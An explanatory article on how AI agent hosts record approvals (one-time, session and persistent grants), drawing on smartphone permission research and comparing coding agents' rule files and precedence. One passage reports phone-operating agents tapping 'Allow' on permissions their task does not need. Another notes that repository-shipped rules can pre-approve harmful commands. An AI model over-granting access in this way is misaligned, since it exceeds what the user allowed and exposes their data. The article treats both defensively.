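# Permission granularity in AI agent tools: one-time approvals, standing permissions and scoped grants

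## What one approval can authorize

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to carry out a task in several steps it chooses itself, such as running commands, editing files, sending email or filling in forms on websites. The software that runs an agent usually asks the user for permission before some of these steps. The user's approval may cover only the step on the screen, or a long run of later steps that the user never sees. Permission granularity is how narrowly the approval limits which actions the agent may take, on which files or accounts, and for how long.

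Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to fix a failing test, and the agent requests permission to run `npm test`, the usual command for running a JavaScript project's tests. The developer can approve this run only, approve the command for the rest of the session, approve it from now on, or refuse. All three approvals let the agent run the tests immediately. They differ in whether the agent will need approval to run them again, either later in the session or in a future one.

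### From a request to a prompt

The language model inside an agent relies on other software to run commands such as `npm test`. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers who build on the company's Claude models, describes the process as a loop. The model emits a structured request containing a tool's name and arguments. The developer's application runs the operation and returns the result, and the model then emits another request or gives its final answer. (Anthropic's own servers run a few tools, including web search.) Each request is a tool call, and one instruction from the user can lead to dozens of them.

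Many of the tools an agent uses are provided by other software, and the Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard for finding and calling them. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) gives a sample tool call that needs just the tool's name, `get_weather`, and one argument, a location set to New York. In the developer's case, the tool is the command shell and the argument is `npm test`.

The host program is the software that runs the agent, shows permission prompts and enforces the user's answers. A permission prompt is the question the host puts to the user before a tool call runs. The Model Context Protocol makes the host responsible for handling the user's decisions, and its principles require the host to get explicit consent before invoking any tool. The protocol cannot enforce this, and it leaves the form of the question to whoever builds the host. Those builders therefore decide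 whether an approval given last week counts as consent to a call made today.

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, shows a prompt for this command with a short description, the command itself and four options: "Yes", "Yes, and don't ask again for: npm test *", a yes that also lets a classifier review later actions in the user's place, and "No". The star stands for any text, so the "don't ask again" option covers later runs of the command on the screen and also `npm test` followed by whatever file names or settings the agent adds. Claude Code offers a lasting option only when the prompt can show everything that option would allow. The star is visible here, but a hurried developer may not read it.

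### The five parts of a grant

A grant is a recorded permission with five parts: who may act, what they may do, to what, for how long, and under what conditions. Most of these parts long predate AI agents. In their 1975 tutorial paper, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder used "principal" for the entity that receives an authorization and "permission" for a particular form of access, such as reading a file. They also described conditions, suggesting that a file's owner might want to allow access only on weekdays between nine and four, or allow changes only if two users agree.

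A one-time approval covers only the act described in the prompt. A session grant lasts until the agent's current session ends. The host program stores a persistent grant and applies it in later sessions until someone removes it. Removing a grant before it would otherwise end is called revocation. Session grants and persistent grants are both standing authorizations, because they allow later acts without another prompt. A scoped grant is a standing authorization limited to stated actions, objects, destinations or tasks.

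It is easy to overlook who an approval applies to, because the prompt seems to come from one agent working on one task. In Claude Code, a saved command approval applies to future sessions anywhere in the same code repository. A developer who saves an approval while fixing a test also approves that command for a session that upgrades a database weeks later. Conditions are also easy to overlook, because the prompt doesn't offer any. It has no option for "only while I am at the keyboard" or "only if you have read nothing from the web in this session", though either might be closer to what the developer had in mind.

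### Allow, ask or deny

Each time the agent makes a tool call, the host program runs a check. The check takes the stored grants and the new call and returns one of three results: allow (run it), ask (show a prompt) or deny (block it). Claude Code's stored rules come in the same three kinds, and Anthropic documents the order in which the program reads them. For a set of rules *R* and a call *c*, the result is:

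- deny, if any deny rule in *R* matches *c*;
- otherwise ask, if any ask rule in *R* matches *c*;
- otherwise allow, if any allow rule in *R* matches *c*;
- otherwise the default, which for most commands in the program's manual mode is to ask.

Suppose *R* holds an allow rule for `npm test *` and a deny rule for `git push *`, which covers the command that sends code to a shared server. Then `npm test` goes ahead and `git push` fails. `npm install`, which downloads other people's code, matches neither rule, so the developer gets a prompt. A deny rule overrides an allow rule even when the allow rule is more specific. For example, a deny rule for every command that starts with `aws` blocks `aws s3 ls` even if an allow rule names exactly that command.

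Chat assistants have a version of the same check. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) surveyed 21 proposed permission systems and tried out five commercial agents. They report that the Claude chatbot has three settings for each permission: "Always allow", "Needs approval" and "Blocked".

The default, which is the last line of the check, matters a lot because nobody can write a rule for every command in advance. Saltzer and Schroeder argued that a system should start from no access and list what it permits, because mistakes are then easier to notice. If a list of permissions is wrong, the system refuses something it should have allowed and a user soon complains, whereas a mistake in a list of prohibitions lets something through, and in normal use nobody may notice. Claude Code follows this advice for most commands, but a built-in set of read-only commands, such as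 `ls` and `grep`, normally runs without a prompt.

The model plays no part in the permission check. Anthropic states that the user's instructions shape what Claude tries to do but don't change what Claude Code allows. If a developer types "feel free to run the tests" into the conversation, that doesn't grant permission, and in manual mode the permission prompt will still appear.

### Breadth and lifetime vary separately

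Two grants with the same duration can allow very different actions, because duration is only one of the five parts of a grant. People tend to sort permissions by duration, treating "once" as the careful choice and "always" as the careless one. Take Git, the program that most developers use to record changes to their code. A persistent grant for `git log *` lets the agent read a project's history until someone removes the rule. A grant for `git *` lasts just as long and is only one word shorter, but it allows every git command, including `git push` and `git clean`, which deletes files.

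How long a grant lasts doesn't determine how much it allows. A grant to run only `npm test` has the same breadth whether it lasts for an afternoon or for years. A short grant can also be more dangerous than a long one. An agent allowed to run any command for ten minutes has enough time to delete a folder, while one allowed only to read a project's history for ten years can't change anything on the disk.

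A permission granted for a session does not always have a definite end. Michael and Roesner tested Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for desktop work, in May and June 2026. A new session started without the permissions of earlier ones, as a user would expect. But old sessions stayed in the app's history, and when a user reopened one, its permissions were still in force.

### Counting the prompts

Standing grants are attractive because they reduce the number of prompts a developer has to answer. Suppose an agent makes 40 tool calls that need permission in each session, and these fall into the same 6 kinds each time, such as running tests, editing files and installing packages. Over 5 sessions, the developer answers 40 × 5 = 200 prompts with one-time approvals. With session grants that each cover a whole kind, the number is 6 × 5 = 30. With persistent grants by kind it is 6, all in the first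 session. In general, for *n* calls of *k* kinds in each of *s* sessions, the three counts are *ns*, *ks* and *k*, so the count for persistent grants does not grow with the number of calls or sessions.

Breadth affects the count as well. Say the 40 calls consist of 15 distinct calls, some of them repeated, and that the same 15 turn up in every session. Grants that cover only an exact repeat then give these figures alongside the others:

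| Form of approval | Prompts in 5 sessions | Calls that run without a prompt | Prompts in 50 sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-time approval | 200 | 0 | 2,000 |
| Session grant, exact call | 75 | 125 | 750 |
| Session grant, whole kind | 30 | 170 | 300 |
| Persistent grant, exact call | 15 | 185 | 15 |
| Persistent grant, whole kind | 6 | 194 | 6 |

A narrow grant that lasts leads to fewer prompts than a broad grant that expires, 15 against 30. This assumes that the agent repeats its commands exactly, which is generous, since a model may well write the same command slightly differently each time. Still, a user who is tired of prompts can adjust either the breadth or the duration of a grant, and need not choose the broadest one. The pressure to reduce prompts is real, since Anthropic puts average use of Claude Code at 20 hours a week and users reach fifty sessions fairly soon at that rate.

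With persistent grants by kind, 194 of the 200 calls run before the user has seen them (middle column). The host program may well list them in the session's transcript, but only after they have run. The user mainly loses the chance to check the arguments beforehand. The Model Context Protocol recommends that programs show a tool's inputs to the user before the call, to prevent malicious or accidental data leaks. Under a standing grant, that preview ends after the first call. This matters little for `npm test`. For a tool that sends email, however, the arguments are the recipient and the text, so a user who has approved one message to a colleague has learned nothing about the next one.

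An approved action can also change while its name stays the same. `npm test` runs whatever script the project lists under "test", so anyone who edits that script also changes what the earlier approval allows.

A prompt protects the user only if the user reads it, and people who face too many prompts tend to approve them out of habit, so showing 200 prompts is not necessarily the safe choice.

### Least privilege

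The standard guide to how much a grant should cover is the principle of least privilege, which comes from the same 1975 paper. Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job", mainly to limit the damage from an accident or error. Least privilege also helps investigators after something has gone wrong, because they only have to examine the few programs that held the privilege in question.

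The principle limits how long a permission lasts as well as how much it covers, though readers usually take it to be about breadth. An agent that is fixing a test needs to run the tests and edit some files, but it doesn't need the developer's email. The definition refers to a job, and this job is over once the test passes. An agent that can still edit those files after that holds more than the least set of permissions, however narrow the original grant was. Both reasons for the principle apply to duration too. A grant can do harm for as long as it is in force, even if nobody remembers it, and an investigator who wants to know how an agent came to delete a file has to consider every grant that was in force at the time.

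Saltzer and Schroeder came close to making this point. Another of their principles requires a system to check every access for authority, and they advised skepticism about any proposal to save time by remembering the result of an earlier check. They meant checks made by the computer. A host program that consults its rules on every call meets that requirement, but the rules record an earlier human decision. This creates a similar weakness, because the circumstances behind the decision can change while the rules stay the same.

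Applied strictly, least privilege would return every agent to one-time approvals. But "The Protection of Information in Computer Systems" also says that protection should be easy enough to use that people routinely apply it correctly, and 200 prompts in 5 sessions fail that test. The paper describes its principles as warnings rather than absolute rules. In practice, neither session grants nor persistent grants match the length of a job. One session may contain several unrelated jobs, and one job may run over several sessions, so a session grant can outlast the job or expire partway through it. A persistent grant always outlasts the job unless somebody remembers to revoke it.

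Revoking an approval is a separate problem. Saltzer and Schroeder observed that if an owner withdraws access to a file while someone is using it, an immediate cutoff may badly disrupt the work, but letting the user finish may be unacceptable if the owner has just realized that the file is sensitive. They thought that provisions for changing permissions mattered at least as much as those for setting them. Yet of the 21 agent permission proposals that Michael and Roesner reviewed, only six clearly let users change or revoke a permission afterwards, and two of those six allow it only between sessions. Two other proposals learn new rules from the user's choices and give the user no way to prevent or undo this learning, which treats a single decision as valid in all future circumstances.

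## How phones moved from permanent to temporary permissions

Years before anyone built a coding agent, smartphone companies had to decide how long an approval should last. In 2011, Android users approved all of an app's permissions at once, and the approval lasted until they uninstalled the app. By the end of 2020, both Android and Apple's iOS offered permissions that expired automatically. Researchers followed users through part of this change and measured how often a standing permission allowed something the user would have refused.

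### All or nothing at installation

According to the Android Open Source Project's *Runtime permissions*, a Google guide for phone makers, users of Android 5.1 and earlier granted permissions when they installed or updated an app. The store listed the permissions the app wanted, such as reading contacts or sending text messages, and the user had to accept them all or cancel the installation. Accepting created a persistent grant for each permission.

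In *Android Permissions*, Felt, Ha and colleagues (2012) tested whether people read these lists. They surveyed 308 Android users online in September 2011, and a month later they watched 25 people choose and install apps on their own phones. In both groups, about 17% looked at the permissions. People tend to overstate their caution in surveys, so the laboratory figure is more useful, though it comes from only 4 of the 24 people counted. Ten others knew about the list but skipped it, and the remaining ten had never noticed it. Three of those who skipped it said they used to read it.

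Understanding was worse, with only 8 of 302 survey respondents (3%) correctly answering all three of their multiple-choice questions about what a permission allows. An answer counted as correct only if it included every correct option and no wrong one, though 53% of answers contained at least one correct option. Some respondents misunderstood a permission's scope. The permission to place calls appeared under the heading "Services that cost you money", and 27 people thought it let an app charge purchases to their credit card, while only 30 knew that it let the app make calls.

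### Ask on first use

Apple's iOS already prompted users the first time an app tried to use their location, contacts or photos. Google adopted this design in Android 6.0, released in 2015, for the permissions it classes as dangerous, meaning those that expose private data or give control over the device. Android still grants lower-risk permissions, such as changing the wallpaper, at installation without a prompt. Permissions granted before the upgrade stayed in force, but users could now revoke them.

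Researchers call this policy "ask on first use". The user's first answer settles all later requests by the same app for the same resource. If *D*(*a*, *p*) is the answer the user gave when app *a* first requested permission *p*, then for any later request in circumstances *c*:

*result*(*a*, *p*, *c*) = *D*(*a*, *p*)

The circumstances in which a user grants a permission don't limit how the app can use it. A user may let an app read their location for a feature that needs it, and the app can then use the same permission for targeted advertising.

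A prompt at the moment of use gives the user some idea of why the app wants access. *Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data* (2026) notes that iOS prompts also show a reason, which the developer must supply, while Android prompts name only the resource.

### How often the first answer is wrong

Ignoring the circumstances in which an app uses a permission can do harm because they often change. For *Android Permissions Remystified*, Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues (2015) gave 36 people modified Android phones for a week and logged about 27 million uses of permissions. In three quarters of these uses, nothing on the phone showed that the app was running, mostly because the screen was off.

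At the end of the week, the participants looked at screenshots from moments when an app had used a sensitive permission and said whether they would have blocked it. Thirty of the 36 participants would have blocked at least one request, and the whole group would have blocked 35% of the 423 requests they saw. They would have blocked 29% of requests from apps in view and 43% of those from apps running out of sight. Their most common reason was that the app didn't seem to need the data, as when one participant said, "I don't know why my alarm clock needs to know where I am."

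Blocking a request had no consequences for these people, because the requests were in the past and no app stopped working. In daily life, they would probably refuse fewer than 35% of requests. Asking users about every request was also impractical, because apps on the average phone requested the sensitive permissions 213 times an hour.

*The Feasibility of Dynamically Granted Permissions* (Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues, 2017) then tested ask on first use directly. In early 2016, 131 people used modified phones for an average of 32 days. About once a day, each user answered an on-screen question about whether they would have allowed something an app had just done. The answer had no effect on the app. The researchers compared each person's first answer for a given app and permission with their later answers for the same pair.

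For the median participant, the first answer matched the later ones about 84% of the time, so ask-on-first-use would have gotten roughly 15% of decisions wrong. Install-time permissions, which amount to allowing everything, matched participants' answers only 25% of the time. Some of the ask-on-first-use errors would have given the app data the user wanted to keep from it, and others would have denied the app access the user wanted it to have.

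The 84% covers two different groups. In the first, 53% of participants allowed or refused nearly everything, and their first answers matched their later ones 93% of the time. Ask on first use worked less well for the other 47%, who gave mixed answers that depended partly on whether the app was in view. Their first answers matched their later ones only 64% of the time.

Asking again when the circumstances change didn't help in a simple version that kept separate answers for when an app was visible and when it was hidden. This would have raised the number of prompts from about 12 to 16 per person and left accuracy at about 83%. A statistical model that combined the app's visibility, the type of permission, the time of day and the user's earlier answers in similar situations cut the error rate from 15.4% to 7.8%. A version that started from other people's answers and then learned from 12 prompts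 to the new user cut it to 3.2%.

All of these figures are based on hypothetical refusals, and more than half of the questions were about one permission, viewing nearby Wi-Fi networks, which can reveal a phone's location. Wijesekera and colleagues also regard 84% as an upper bound. On a real Android 6 phone, the first prompt often appears when an app is only checking something harmless, such as which location services the phone has. Android then applies the user's answer to later requests that do expose their location.

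### One yes for a whole group

On Android, a user's first answer to a prompt can also cover permissions that the app had not yet requested. *Permissions on Android*, Google's overview for app developers, explains that Android groups related permissions, such as those for sending and receiving text messages, to reduce the number of prompts. The prompt refers to the group, and the settings screen generally shows permissions by group too.

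In *Silent Consent, Persistent Risk*, Akanji, Egele and Stringhini (2026) installed simple apps on Android 16 and granted each one the single permission it requested. They then updated each app to a version that requested another permission from the same group. Android granted the second permission without a prompt in every group of dangerous permissions. They give the example of an app that reads text messages to pick up login codes. An update can add the permission to send messages, and anyone who gains control of the app can then run up charges on premium numbers.

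Of the 2.2 million apps for which the researchers had more than one version, 17% had at some point added a permission from a group the app already used. This figure is based on the permissions declared in the apps' files, so it shows how many apps could widen their access this way but gives little indication of how many users were affected. Apps do gain permissions this way in ordinary use, as they did 23 times on one phone that the researchers monitored for 96 days.

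### Permissions that expire

In 2019, Apple added a temporary choice to the location prompt in iOS 13. Apple's developer reference page *requestWhenInUseAuthorization()* lists the prompt's three options. "Allow While Using App" gives a permission that doesn't expire, "Allow Once" gives one that ends when the app is no longer in use, and "Don't Allow" prevents the app from asking again. In 2020, Google added a temporary option, "Only this time", to Android 11 for location, the microphone and the camera.

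Despite their names, both temporary options are closer to session grants than to one-time approvals, because the app can read the location many times before the permission ends. According to Android Developers' *Request runtime permissions*, access continues while the app is on the screen and briefly after the user leaves it. If the app has started a foreground service, a task that keeps running behind other apps and shows a notification, access continues until that task stops. On iOS, a run-tracking app that displays the blue location indicator likewise keeps its "once" permission for the whole run.

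| Permission | What the user sees | What the phone stores | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installation list (Android 5.1 and earlier) | One list to accept or refuse | A grant for everything on the list | When the user removes the app |
| Runtime prompt (Android 6.0 onward) | A prompt when the app requests access | The answer for that app and permission | When the user changes it, or after months without use |
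| "Only this time" (Android 11 onward) | One of three buttons | A temporary grant | Soon after the user leaves the app, unless a foreground service is running |
| "Allow Once" (iOS 13 onward) | One of three buttons | A temporary grant | When the app is no longer in use |
| "Allow While Using App" (iOS) | One of three buttons | A lasting grant that works only during use | When the user changes it |
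| "Always" (iOS 13 onward) | A second prompt, some time after the first | A lasting grant that includes background use | When the user changes it |
| Selected photos (iOS 14 onward) | A screen for choosing photos | Access to the chosen photos | When the user changes the selection |

Refusals last longer than these temporary approvals. One "Don't Allow" on iOS stops further prompts from that app, and since Android 11 a second "Deny" has had the same effect. A user who keeps choosing "once" will keep seeing the prompt, and so has a reason to give in and choose the lasting option. In Apple's 2019 developer talk *What's New in Core Location*, the engineer Adam Driscoll thought that apps whose users want to see their position on a map every time they open the app would probably end up with the lasting permission "sooner or later".

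Apple made "Always" location access harder to grant by accident. iOS 12 offered it in the first prompt, and iOS 13 removed it from there. If an app requests "Always" and the user picks "Allow While Using App", the settings screen shows the narrower permission, but iOS tells the app it has the broader one. iOS holds back the app's background location events until the user doesn't seem busy, then shows a second prompt where the user can keep the narrower permission or change to "Always". According to *Adapting to the new 'allow just once' location permission in iOS 13*, an account of the change by the software firm Q42, iOS also later shows users a short report of where an app has tracked them. Users can then judge the permission by how the app has used it.

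Selected-photo access, which Apple introduced in iOS 14 in 2020 and Google in Android 14, limits which photos an app can see rather than how long its access lasts. An app that needs one picture for a profile no longer needs access to the whole library.

### Clearing out old permissions

Android 11 also began resetting an app's sensitive permissions if the user doesn't open it for a few months, at least three according to the technology news site 9to5Google. The reset has the same effect as choosing "Deny" in the settings, according to Android Developers. It first applied only to apps built for Android 11 or later. The Android Developers Blog (2021) announced that Google would extend it to phones running Android 6.0 to 10, starting in December 2021, with a setting to turn it off for particular apps. iOS had no automatic reset when *Stuck in the Permissions With You* (2023) compared the two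 systems.

The reset depends on whether the user opens the app, not on whether the app uses the permission. A weather app that someone checks every morning can keep microphone access for years without ever recording anything.

There is little evidence on how people use these newer features. *I do (not) need that Feature!* (Prange, Knierim et al., 2024) followed 132 Android users, mostly young Europeans, for two weeks. Software checked their phones' permissions every two hours and asked them why any had changed. Users often revoked several permissions in quick succession, mainly from apps they rarely opened or whose main function didn't need the permission. However, the records may include temporary permissions that expired and permissions that Android itself reset, so they are a poor guide to how often people choose "Only this time".

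Awareness of phone permissions seems to be low. Winterhalter, Moreno and colleagues report in *PermWatch* (2025) that the same study found users knew little about which permissions were in force. None of the developers or phone users in *Stuck in the Permissions With You* mentioned Android's automatic checks. This low awareness is a good argument for automatic expiry, which works even when the user has forgotten that the permission exists.

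### What differs for agents

Phone permissions come from a short, fixed list. Android 2.2 defined 134 of them, and an app's developer has to declare in advance which ones the app may request. When a user lets an app read contacts, it is clear exactly which later requests that answer covers. But a coding agent writes its commands as it works, so nobody can list them beforehand. To apply ask-on-first-use to an agent, someone first has to decide which later commands count as the same request. In the formula above, *p* could stand for one exact command or for anything the agent runs in the shell.

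An agent's tasks can also differ from one session to the next, whereas a weather app needs the location for much the same reason each day. A user's first answer may therefore be wrong for later requests more often with agents than the 15% that Wijesekera and colleagues measured on phones, though a study of phone apps can't show this.

Agents that operate phones can answer permission prompts themselves. *"Allow" to Achieve, Over-Privileged Inadvertently* (2026) examines how trying to complete a task leads such agents to approve too much. One remedy it tests is an instruction to tap "Allow" only when the task strictly requires it. For example, an agent setting up a calendar event with an alert should allow notifications, but an agent editing a playlist should refuse if the music app requests the user's contacts. If the agent taps the ordinary "Allow" button, the music app keeps access to the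 contacts after the playlist is finished, and the user may never have seen the prompt.

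## How coding agents store an approval

When a developer tells a coding agent not to ask again, the host program determines which later commands the approval covers and saves this as a rule in a settings file. The file's location controls which projects, and sometimes which people, the rule applies to.

### From click to rule in Claude Code

If the developer picks "Yes, and don't ask again for: npm test *", Claude Code runs the tests and saves an allow rule, `Bash(npm test *)`, where Bash is the tool that runs shell commands. According to Anthropic, the rule goes into `.claude/settings.local.json` in the top folder of the git repository. Claude Code reads the rule from there even when a later session starts in a subfolder.

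The rule also applies in the repository's worktrees, which are extra working copies for developing several versions of the code at once. In each worktree, Claude Code uses the rules saved in the main copy. So a developer who creates a worktree to let an agent try something risky also gives that agent every approval already saved for the project. On Windows and outside git repositories, Claude Code saves the rule in a different place.

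Claude Code drops approvals to change files when the session ends and never writes them to the settings file. The developer has to approve edits again in the next session, but approvals to run commands or fetch pages from a particular website still apply a year later.

One approval can save several rules, because agents often join commands with `&&`, which runs the next command if the previous one succeeds. If the agent asks to run `git status && npm test` and the developer picks "don't ask again", Claude Code saves a rule only for `npm test`, because `git status` only reads information and needs no approval. After that, `npm test` can run without a prompt in any joined command whose other parts are also allowed. `npm test && git push` would still bring up a prompt, because `git push` hasn't been approved. Claude Code saves up to five rules for one joined command. If one part moves into a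 folder outside the project, Claude Code saves a rule for reading that folder.

Claude Code sometimes leaves out the lasting option because the prompt couldn't show everything it would allow. The developer can still approve the action once or write a rule by hand in the `/permissions` screen. For example, Anthropic directs users to write rules by hand for `find` commands that delete the files they find. It seems right to require the extra effort for commands where it's hardest to see what a lasting approval would allow.

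A developer can attach a comment to a plain "Yes" or "No", but not to an option that creates a standing approval. After a plain "Yes", Claude Code runs the command before passing the comment to the model, so a comment such as "only on the test database" would arrive too late to limit that command. Before version 2.1.235, pressing Shift+Tab while typing a comment on a file prompt approved the action for the rest of the session and discarded the comment.

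To revoke a saved approval, the developer removes its rule in `/permissions`, which lists every rule and the file it comes from. The change takes effect at the agent's next tool call, even in the middle of a task.

Many users now see these prompts less often because Anthropic has made auto mode the default for interactive sessions in the terminal and VS Code. In auto mode, a second model reviews actions. Deny rules still block matching calls in every mode, and ask rules still bring up a prompt in auto mode.

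### The same click in Codex

According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the company's coding agent, Codex, normally runs commands in a sandbox, where the operating system limits which files and network addresses a program can reach. Inside the sandbox, Codex can edit the project and run commands without asking, but it can't use the network or write elsewhere on the disk. `npm test` would therefore usually run without a prompt, while `npm install` needs approval because it downloads code.

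According to *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026), the user can approve an action once or approve that type of action for the session when an approval prompt appears. A user of the terminal program can also add the command to an allowlist. Codex then writes a rule to `~/.codex/rules/default.rules`, in the user's home folder, and skips the prompt when the command runs again. Because the file belongs to the user and not to a project, an approval given in one repository also applies in others.

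A Codex rule contains the words a command must begin with and a decision about how to handle matching commands. OpenAI's *Rules*, which describes the feature as experimental, gives the example of `gh`, `pr`, `view`, a command for viewing a proposed code change on GitHub. Codex may suggest the opening words, and OpenAI tells users to review the suggestion carefully. Review matters because Codex is then proposing the scope of its own permission. OpenAI's *Auto-review* recommends precise openings such as `cargo test` over broad ones such as `python`, which would cover any Python program.

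An allow rule in Codex lets a command run without a prompt and outside the sandbox. A user who saves an approval for `npm install` to avoid interruptions therefore also gives that command, and any scripts it starts, access beyond the project folder. OpenAI's engineers use allow rules for viewing code changes and for inspecting Kubernetes, a system that runs software across many servers. Those rules last indefinitely, but they cover only read-only commands.

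### Copilot, Cursor and Gemini CLI

GitHub Copilot in Visual Studio Code (VS Code), Microsoft's code editor, lets the user choose separately what an approval covers and how long it lasts. Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions* lists "Allow Once" as the default for commands, web pages and files. A menu offers broader approvals. For a command, the user can approve the exact text or any command that starts with a suggested prefix, such as `npm run build`, either "in this Session" or with "Always Allow". For a file, the approval can cover that file or, in some cases, a folder, which may be the whole repository containing it. Approval to read doesn't include approval to edit.

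"Always Allow" saves command and website approvals in the user's VS Code settings, so they apply to every project on that computer. When the agent runs on a remote machine, that machine keeps its own approvals. An older version of the agent software, which Microsoft will remove in February 2027, also offers approvals limited to one workspace (the project open in the editor). Microsoft's *Explore Agentic Development* suggests a workspace approval for a developer who trusts the commands of `uv`, a Python project manager, in one project.

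GitHub's terminal agent, Copilot CLI, offers approval by project. GitHub's *Allowing and denying tool use* describes a "don't ask again in this repo" option, which saves the approval and the repository's location to a file in the user's home folder. Website approvals apply to every project. The command `/reset-allowed-tools` revokes the session's permissions and the saved tool approvals for the current location, but the user has to edit the file to remove approvals for other projects.

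Cursor, a code editor built around AI agents, has an "Add to allowlist" button on some prompts, which adds an entry to a list in the app's settings. An entry can be as broad as `git`, which covers every git command. Cursor runs allowlisted commands immediately and outside the sandbox, as Codex does. In the Cursor forum thread *Where is the terminal command allowlist?*, participants were unsure whether an option on the prompt applied to one command or to all of them. One wrote that if the approval lasted forever, "I would like a way to review and revoke that." According to Cursor's *Run Modes*, the company retired its "Ask Every Time" mode for new users in May 2026. An empty allowlist now has the same effect.

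Google's Gemini CLI, a terminal agent, has an option labeled "Allow for all future sessions". According to Google's *Policy engine*, the resulting rule applies in the mode the user was in and in every more permissive mode. An approval given in the read-only planning mode therefore applies in every mode, but one given in the ordinary mode doesn't apply during planning. The program reads the user's rules from `~/.gemini/policies`, and a bug report copied on Good First Issue says that approvals are saved there in `auto-saved.toml`. Google's *An important update transitioning Gemini CLI to Antigravity CLI* (2026) announced that Gemini CLI would stop working for free, Pro and Ultra accounts on June 18, 2026, and Google's *Gemini Code Assist consumer accounts* confirms that it did. Business customers and holders of paid API keys can still use it.

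| Agent | Choices for approval | What a lasting approval covers | Lifetime | Where the host stores it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, commands | Once; "don't ask again" | The command pattern on the prompt, throughout one repository | Until removed | `.claude/settings.local.json` in the repository |
| Claude Code, file edits | Once; rest of session | File changes named by the option | Until the session ends | Not in a settings file |
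| Codex | Once; session; add to allowlist | Commands with the same opening words, run outside the sandbox | Session, or until removed | `~/.codex/rules/default.rules` for the allowlist |
| Copilot in VS Code | Once; session; "Always Allow" | Exact command or opening words; one web host; a file or folder | Session, or until removed | User settings, for commands and websites |
| Copilot CLI | Once; session; "don't ask again in this repo" | The approved tool use in one repository or folder | Session, or until removed | `~/.copilot/permissions-config.json` |
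| Cursor | Once; "Add to allowlist" | A command or its opening words, run outside the sandbox | Until removed | The list in the app's settings |
| Gemini CLI | Once; "Allow for all future sessions" | The approved tool use, in the same mode and more permissive ones | Until removed | `~/.gemini/policies` |

None of the persistent approvals in the table expires. A command approval in these agents stays until someone deletes it, even if the agent never uses it again. Android, by contrast, eventually resets the permissions of an app that nobody opens.

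Kiro, Amazon's coding editor, makes the stored rule easier to see. As Kiro's *Permissions* describes, clicking "Always allow" opens two more controls before anything is saved, one for the pattern and one for where the rule applies (this session, this workspace or all workspaces). If the agent asked to run `git add contents/docs/`, Kiro suggests `git add *`, which the user can edit before confirming. This takes more effort than a single click, and a user in a hurry can still accept the suggestion, but it makes the breadth of the rule a separate decision.

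Other products store approvals by tool, which can make them much broader. According to Snowflake's *Permission modes*, choosing "Always allow" for a tool means the company's coding agent won't ask about it again on that machine. If the tool is the command shell, that approval would cover deleting files as well as running tests.

### When rules conflict

As saved approvals accumulate, one will eventually match a command that another rule forbids. Claude Code always checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, so the deny rule takes precedence. Codex applies the strictest matching decision, ranking "forbidden" above "prompt" and "prompt" above "allow". In Copilot CLI, a deny rule overrides both saved approvals and the option that allows everything.

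Gemini CLI compares numbers instead. Each rule has a priority *p* from 0 to 999, and each source of rules has a base number *b*, which is 4 for the user and 5 for a company administrator. The rule with the highest total applies:

*final priority* = *b* + *p*/1000

If a user denies `git push` with priority 100 and allows all `git` commands with priority 200, the totals are 4.100 and 4.200, so Gemini CLI allows the push. Claude Code would block it under the same two rules. In Gemini CLI, an administrator's deny rule with priority 20 would total 5.020 and block the push.

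Priorities make exceptions possible. A Gemini CLI user can deny all commands for a cloud service and still allow one that only lists files, which Claude Code's strict order rules out. But nobody can tell what Gemini CLI blocks from its deny rules alone, because an allow rule may have a higher priority. The strict order seems safer for approvals that people save with a click during a task, since a careless click can't override an earlier deny rule. Kiro keeps the strict order and lets a rule contain its own exceptions, so a user can allow `npm *` but exclude `npm publish*`, which releases code to the public.

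A rule that looks like a prohibition may not block a command. In VS Code, setting a command to `false` makes Copilot ask before running it, even if "Always Allow" or a session approval would otherwise permit it. But Copilot can approve read-only and sandboxed commands before it checks these rules, so they can run without a prompt even if a `false` rule matches.

Claude Code's order has an exception too. Users can install add-ons called mods, and one kind can approve a call that a deny rule refuses. By default, mods can't do this when a company manages the settings or the user has signed in with a Team or Enterprise account.

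### User, project and company settings

Claude Code reads permission rules from several files. The user's own file, `~/.claude/settings.json`, applies to all projects. A project's `.claude/settings.json` is shared with everyone who works on the repository, while the local file that stores clicked approvals normally stays on one developer's computer. Companies can add managed settings, which the other files can't override. A deny rule in any of these places overrides an allow rule in any other, so a developer can block something the project allows, and vice versa.

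A company can also make its managed settings the only settings that can define permission rules, so approvals that developers saved earlier no longer have any effect. Codex has a similar layer of company requirements, which OpenAI uses to keep its own engineers' agents in a sandbox.

In Cursor, one source of approvals can replace another entirely. Cursor's *permissions.json reference* ranks the team administrator's settings first, then files named `permissions.json`, then the list in the app. Cursor combines the entries in the user's file and the project's file, but if either contains a list of allowed commands, Cursor ignores the commands the user has approved in the app and hides the "Add to allowlist" button. A developer's saved approvals can therefore work in one project but not in another where a colleague has added a `permissions.json` file with a list of allowed commands.

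### Approvals that come with a repository

Teams share permission rules through a project's repository so that, if everyone runs the same tests, one person can write the rule and spare the others the prompt. But anyone who downloads the repository also gets approvals they never gave, for commands that will run on their own computer. If the repository is unfamiliar, the rules may come from someone who wants the agent to do harm.

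Claude Code shows a workspace trust dialog that asks whether the user trusts the folder. Until the user accepts, Claude Code doesn't apply the allow rules in the project's shared settings file or open the extra folders the file lists. The dialog shows those rules and folders. Deny and ask rules apply immediately because they can only restrict the agent. The local settings file usually skips this check because it is the developer's own. If git tracks that file, however, it may have come with the repository, so Claude Code holds back its allow rules too. Neither project file can start a session in auto mode or in the mode that bypasses prompts.

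Accepting the dialog is itself a broad, persistent grant. Claude Code stores the answer for the whole repository, except for any other repository nested inside it. If the user starts in their home folder, the trust lasts only for that session. The dialog covers many permissions with one answer, as did Android's old installation list, which few users read. Developers may read more carefully, but they also see the dialog when they want to get started and haven't yet seen what the agent will do.

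A script can't answer a dialog, so when one starts Claude Code in a folder the user hasn't trusted, the program skips the project's allow rules and prints a warning. It may still use other content from the repository, including commands the project has set to run automatically, so Anthropic advises users to decide beforehand what an unfamiliar repository may run.

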